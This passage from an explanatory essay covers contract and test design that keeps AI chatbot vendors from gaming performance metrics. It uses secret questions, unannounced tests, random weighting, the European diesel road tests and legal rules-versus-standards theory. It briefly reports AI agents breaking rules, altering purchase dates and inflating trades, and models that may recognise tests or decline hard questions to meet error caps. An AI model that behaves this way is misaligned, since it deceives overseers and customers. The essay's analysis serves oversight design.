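A single average can also mislead when chatbots handle different mixes of questions. Suppose chatbot A gets 20% of hard questions and 0.5% of easy ones wrong, while chatbot B gets 25% and 1% wrong. A is better at both. But if A handles 800 hard questions and 200 easy ones, and B handles 200 hard and 800 easy, A's overall error rate is 16.1% and B's is 5.8%. This effect is called Simpson's paradox. Reporting error rates for hard and easy questions separately avoids it, and also stops a vendor from improving its reported result by sending hard questions elsewhere.

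### Secret questions and unannounced tests

A vendor that doesn't know the test questions cannot train its chatbot on the answers. According to Manheim, secrecy works best when people use a metric once and then replace it, as with an exam paper. If they reuse it, others can gradually work out from the results what counts, and officials who want good results themselves may leak the details.

Secret test questions can become known faster with AI systems. If the vendor runs the chatbot on its own servers, every test question passes through them. Suppose the retailer draws 1,000 questions at random each quarter from a secret bank of 5,000. After four quarters, the vendor's logs will contain about 59% of the bank. The retailer would do better to retire each question after one use, but then it has to pay for 4,000 new ones a year.

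Secret tests, like those that GSA's March draft allowed, also conflict with fair notice, because a contractor can't check them for mistakes. Exam boards publish the syllabus and keep only the questions secret. A contract can likewise state the property, the types of question and the scoring rules in advance, then release the questions and graded answers after each test so that the contractor can appeal. Releasing the questions does little harm if they were already due to be retired. This approach doesn't work for a term such as "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody has defined what it covers.

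Unannounced tests make it harder for contractors to perform well only while somebody is measuring, as the hospitals did when they called in extra staff. The better language model described earlier would cost the retailer's vendor $45,000 a quarter if every customer used it. Suppose the retailer tests the chatbot on one random day in each 90-day quarter. A vendor that runs the better model on only 30 days saves $30,000, but the test has a two-thirds chance of falling on one of the other 60. On average, the vendor loses money if the penalty is more than $45,000. This threshold is the same however many days the vendor skips, because the saving and the chance of being caught both rise in proportion to the days skipped.

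The calculation assumes that the vendor can't recognise the test and that one day's results reliably distinguish the two models. A randomly chosen day may also be unusual. In the week before Christmas, for example, an honest vendor's chatbot will face many more questions about late parcels.

### When the vendor doesn't know what will count

A buyer can also keep the vendor unsure about which results will affect its pay. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that the content of civil service exams should be unpredictable, so that candidates would study the whole subject. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this kind of uncertainty does more good than harm.

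In their model, an agent, such as a chatbot vendor, works on two tasks, which could be improving answers about parcels and about refunds. One task is easier to improve, and only the vendor knows which. The retailer wants progress on both, but if the contract pays the same published rate for each, the vendor puts all its effort into the easier one. Letting the vendor choose from a menu of published contracts doesn't solve this. As long as pay rises in a straight line with each score, no menu can make both kinds of vendor, those who find parcels easier and those who find refunds easier, work on both tasks.

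Now suppose that only one score will count and a coin toss decides which. A vendor that dislikes risk will want a decent score on both. In the simplest version, the effort on the cheaper task exceeds the effort on the other by

ln(λ) / (*rβ*),

where λ is how many times as much the harder task costs, *β* is the payment per point and *r* is the vendor's aversion to risk. With λ = 1.2 and *β* = 1, a vendor with *r* = 4 divides its effort about 55 to 45, and one with *r* = 1 divides it about 71 to 29. If *r* is below about 0.4, the vendor gambles on the cheaper task and ignores the other.

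The vendor will want a higher fee for bearing this risk. Published weights are therefore better when the retailer already knows which task is cheaper, when the vendor cares little about risk, or when the retailer has little need for balance between the tasks. Uncertain weights work best when the two tasks cost nearly the same, or when the vendor is very risk-averse and the scores are accurate. Ederer and colleagues also find uncertainty useful when measurement is expensive. A retailer with ten concerns could measure two chosen at random each quarter.

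These results are theoretical and fit AI contracts only partly. A vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to worry about a coin toss that decides a tenth of one customer's fee. The method also fails if the vendor builds the coin toss into the training reward, because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and the average of the two possible schemes equals a published scheme with equal weights. Secret questions don't have this problem, because they work by keeping the answers out of training rather than by making the vendor cautious.

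### Choosing the metric afterwards

In another version of the model, the buyer sees both scores before choosing which will count more. Ederer and colleagues find that this balances effort better than a coin toss and exposes the agent to less risk. The buyer will put more weight on the worse score, so the agent doesn't gain by neglecting a task.

Manheim is more cautious about designing a whole metric after the event, because people who do so often end up justifying a decision they have already made. He would leave only part of the metric open, such as the weights or the right to discard a gamed measure, and let someone not directly involved make the choice. Late decisions also delay feedback. For example, a vendor might learn only in December what counted in January, when it is too late to respond.

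A buyer with full discretion could fail any vendor it disliked, which is the worry about GSA's freedom to add factors to its assessments. A contract can avoid much of this risk by fixing the procedure in advance. It might list six metrics and have an outsider draw two at random at the end of the year. This prevents the buyer from choosing the metrics that suit it, while still keeping the vendor from knowing which two to game.

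### Europe's road tests for diesel cars

Measuring a product in normal use removes most of the difference between the test and what customers get. Europe made this change to its emissions test for diesel cars, which had taken place only in a laboratory.

The laboratory limits had become much stricter, with little effect on emissions on the road. ICCT's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018) found almost no reduction in NOx between cars built to the Euro 2 standard of the 1990s and the later Euro 5 standard. ICCT (2014) tested 15 early cars built to the next standard, Euro 6, and found that they emitted on average 7.1 times the limit. The best car just met the limit, and the worst emitted 25 times the limit. In a later ICCT compilation of tests on 541 diesel cars, the Euro 5 cars averaged 4.1 times their limit.

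On these figures, the newer Euro 6 cars polluted somewhat less than the Euro 5 cars, emitting about 570 milligrams per kilometre compared with about 740. They exceeded their limit by a larger multiple because it was lower, at 80 milligrams per kilometre instead of 180.

In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, a car fitted with portable instruments is driven on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, in towns, in the country and on motorways. New types of diesel car had to take the test from January 2016, for monitoring only, and had to pass it from September 2017. The rules allowed cars to emit more on the road than in the laboratory (ICCT, 2016). The first road limit was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and was due to fall to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020.

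The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that Euro 6 cars approved under the road test emit "substantially less" NOx than models approved before it. The Commission designed the test, so it has a stake in the finding. Comparing older and newer models also can't separate the effect of the test from the effects of better technology and the Volkswagen scandal. But stricter laboratory limits had done little to reduce emissions on the road for years, so the new test probably caused much of the improvement.

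The first two sets of RDE rules left emissions from cold starts, which matter a lot on short trips, to a third set. The test applies only under certain conditions, such as temperatures between −7 °C and 35 °C, so a car could still pollute more on a colder morning. It does not affect older cars already on the road. Someone also has to attach the instruments, so whoever prepares the car knows a test is coming.

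Roadside sensors avoid this last problem by measuring the exhaust of cars as they drive past. IVL's *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* pooled more than 200,000 readings from four countries. The averages for each make and engine family agreed well with those from portable instruments. One brief reading reveals little about a single car, but thousands of readings can identify a model that needs further investigation.

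The retailer's equivalent is to score a random sample of real customer conversations. This is expensive because graders have to look up each order to find the right answer. Customers may not want strangers reading their messages. A postal strike could raise the error rate without any change in the chatbot. Scoring real conversations also catches wrong answers only after customers have received them. Europe kept an improved laboratory test alongside the road test, and the retailer has similar reasons to keep testing the chatbot before each release.

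### Honest contractors and noisy tests

The extra allowance in Europe's road test partly covers errors in the portable instruments. Any target based on a sample needs a similar allowance, or some honest contractors will be penalised.

Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 1.8%, under the 2% cap, and the retailer scores 1,000 random conversations a quarter. The measured rate has about a 27% chance of exceeding the cap in any one quarter, and about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A vendor in this position may start gaming the target just to protect itself from bad luck.

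The retailer could penalise only results of 2.9% or more. A vendor exactly at the cap would then have less than a 5% chance of an undeserved penalty each quarter, but a vendor with a true rate of 2.5% would avoid a penalty about three-quarters of the time. A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. With 10,000 conversations and a plain 2% cap, the honest vendor fails about 6% of the time, and the vendor at 2.5% almost never passes. But the retailer would have to pay for ten times as much grading.

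### Weaker rewards and duties to report changes

Paying a vendor for every reduction in the error rate encourages it to keep pushing the metric down, possibly beyond the range where the metric means much. A cap of 2% gives no reward for going lower. Manheim calls this limiting maximisation. However, a limit can become a target. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Similarly, a vendor with an error rate of 0.8% might switch to a cheaper model and let the rate rise to 1.9%.

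The retailer could also take the metric out of the payment formula and use it only to find problems. Multitask theory supports weak incentives when a contract leaves important work unmeasured. But a metric meant for finding problems may later be used to judge performance. The phonics test in English schools began as a way to find young children at risk of reading difficulties, but Manheim describes how it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

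If the penalty for missing a target is small, some contractors will accept the penalty. A contract can address this by setting mild consequences for a bad score and severe ones for concealment. US car law similarly banned defeat devices as well as limiting emissions. A software contract could forbid any feature that handles test conversations differently from real ones, and require the vendor to disclose anything that might have that effect. Such a ban would be hard to apply to a model that had learned to recognise tests without anyone planning it.

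A duty to report changes is useful because a test result applies only to the version tested, and Li and colleagues found that newer models do not always break fewer rules. GSA's clause requires 30 days' notice of a material change, but notice achieves little unless it leads to a new test. The parties can avoid arguments about what is "material" by listing the changes that count, such as new weights, a new system prompt, or a new filter or tool.

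A contract can reasonably let the vendor make small edits at once and record them in a dated log, and require advance notice and a full retest only for a new model. Requiring both for every change would burden a vendor that edits its prompt every week, and no vendor should have to wait 30 days to correct a dangerous answer. A vendor that licenses its model from a supplier will also need the supplier to tell it about changes.

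### A number or "reasonable efforts"

Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and a vague one a standard. Thomas (2025) defines a contract term as precise to the extent that the parties decided what it requires when drafting it, and as vague to the extent that someone has to decide this when interpreting it. "At most 2% wrong answers on this test set" is close to a pure rule, and "reasonable efforts to answer accurately" is close to a pure standard.

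Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observes that rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. Vendors like numerical targets because they are predictable, but that predictability also makes them easy to game.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, defend vague terms against the usual objection that courts can't enforce them reliably. Their defence is based on who picks the proxy and when. The parties pick the proxy for a precise rule when they sign, while a court picks the proxy for a vague standard later, from the evidence both sides offer. A chatbot vendor held to a standard can't be sure whether a judge will look at wrong answers, declined questions or complaints, and faking good results on all of them may cost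 more than improving the chatbot. Scott and Triantis borrow an example from baseball. Contracts there do not commonly pay players for each home run, because a player might then try for one when the team needs something else. They more often offer bonuses for honours that reflect overall performance, such as being named the league's most valuable player.

Standards can also help when a metric fails without any gaming. Gulf Oil had agreed to sell jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines at a price linked to a published figure for one kind of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation stopped this figure from tracking the market. The court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest that the contract could have named the index "or any other appropriate index". A retailer's contract could likewise allow a replacement measure if the error rate stops tracking whether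 problems are solved.

The flexibility of vague terms also creates uncertainty. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, Choi and Triantis (2010) describe how such terms led to disputes and the threat of expensive litigation after the financial crisis. Choosing a stricter-sounding adjective may not help. According to *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014), many drafters believe that "best efforts" is stricter than "reasonable efforts", but US courts have rejected the distinction.

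A standard's fairness also depends on who interprets it. Scott and Triantis's defence assumes an unbiased court. Under GSA's clause, the government can suspend use of a model before a judge has considered whether the contractor's efforts were reasonable, which gives vendors a reason to please the officials in charge. Large vendors can also influence what counts as reasonable. If all the leading chatbots decline hard questions, declining starts to look like normal practice.

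Most commercial contracts mix precise terms with vague ones. Scott and Triantis explain that courts tend to treat a list of precise terms as complete, so a judge would have little reason to add a duty to solve problems to a contract that contains only a 2% cap. A vague duty on its own may be too indefinite to enforce. The retailer could keep the cap, state that the cap is meant to get customers' problems solved, and forbid the vendor from meeting it by making the chatbot less helpful. Those additions would probably have settled the argument about the apologies.

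### What fills the gaps for an AI agent

No contract can cover everything, because foreseeing every situation would cost too much and some facts are too hard to prove in court. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete in much the same way.

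Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward doesn't mention it, the robot may knock it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, knowing that the employer would object to breaking it and that a court or a manager would probably take the employer's side. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI systems that can fill gaps as people do.

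Language models have made part of this easier because they learn a lot about unwritten rules from their training text. A current model could easily predict that a retailer would object to altered purchase dates. But Li and colleagues' models broke rules in ways that the same models later rated as unethical, so this knowledge doesn't always control what an agent does. A human clerk who altered dates would also risk dismissal or prosecution, but an AI agent has no job or savings to lose.

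The vendor does have something to lose, so the contract can make it responsible for whatever its agent does. The contract can also require the vendor to include the refund policy, and the reason for it, wherever it includes the 75% target. This takes little effort and is worth doing, since adding one sentence to the prompt stopped the inflated trades in *CoffeeBench*. But the buyer still has to check the agent's actions.

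### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a contractor can meet a target with a real fix or with a cosmetic one that costs $1 million less. If the buyer discovers the cosmetic fix, the contractor pays a penalty of $2.5 million, which is 25% of a $10 million order. With a probability of detection *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × $2.5 million. The real fix is cheaper on average only if this exceeds $1 million, so *p* must be above

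1 / 2.5 = 40%.

A buyer can get about a 40% chance of detection over a year from four independent quarterly tests that each have a 12% chance, since 1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40.

The 25% figure comes from GSA's clause, where it is a cap on decommissioning costs, not a fixed fine. If those costs were only $800,000, the penalty would be smaller than the saving, and even certain detection would not deter the contractor.

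But a contractor caught cheating usually loses more than the penalty. If termination cost it $2 million in future profit, the required probability of detection would fall to 1/4.5, or 22%. A US contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can also owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. If that loss was $1 million, the total at stake would rise to $7.5 million and the required probability would fall to 13%. The government would have to prove that the contractor knew its claim was false, which is much easier when the contractor invented an error rate than when it claimed to have made reasonable efforts.

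A right to correct violations, like the one in the Pentagon's templates, weakens the deterrent against gaming a target. Suppose a cosmetic fix costs almost nothing and the real repair costs $1 million. If a contractor that is caught only has to make the repair, cheating is cheaper on average unless detection is certain. Buyers have good reasons to let contractors correct honest mistakes, but to keep the deterrent, the contract could also make a contractor that concealed a problem repay its fees for the whole period before the correction.
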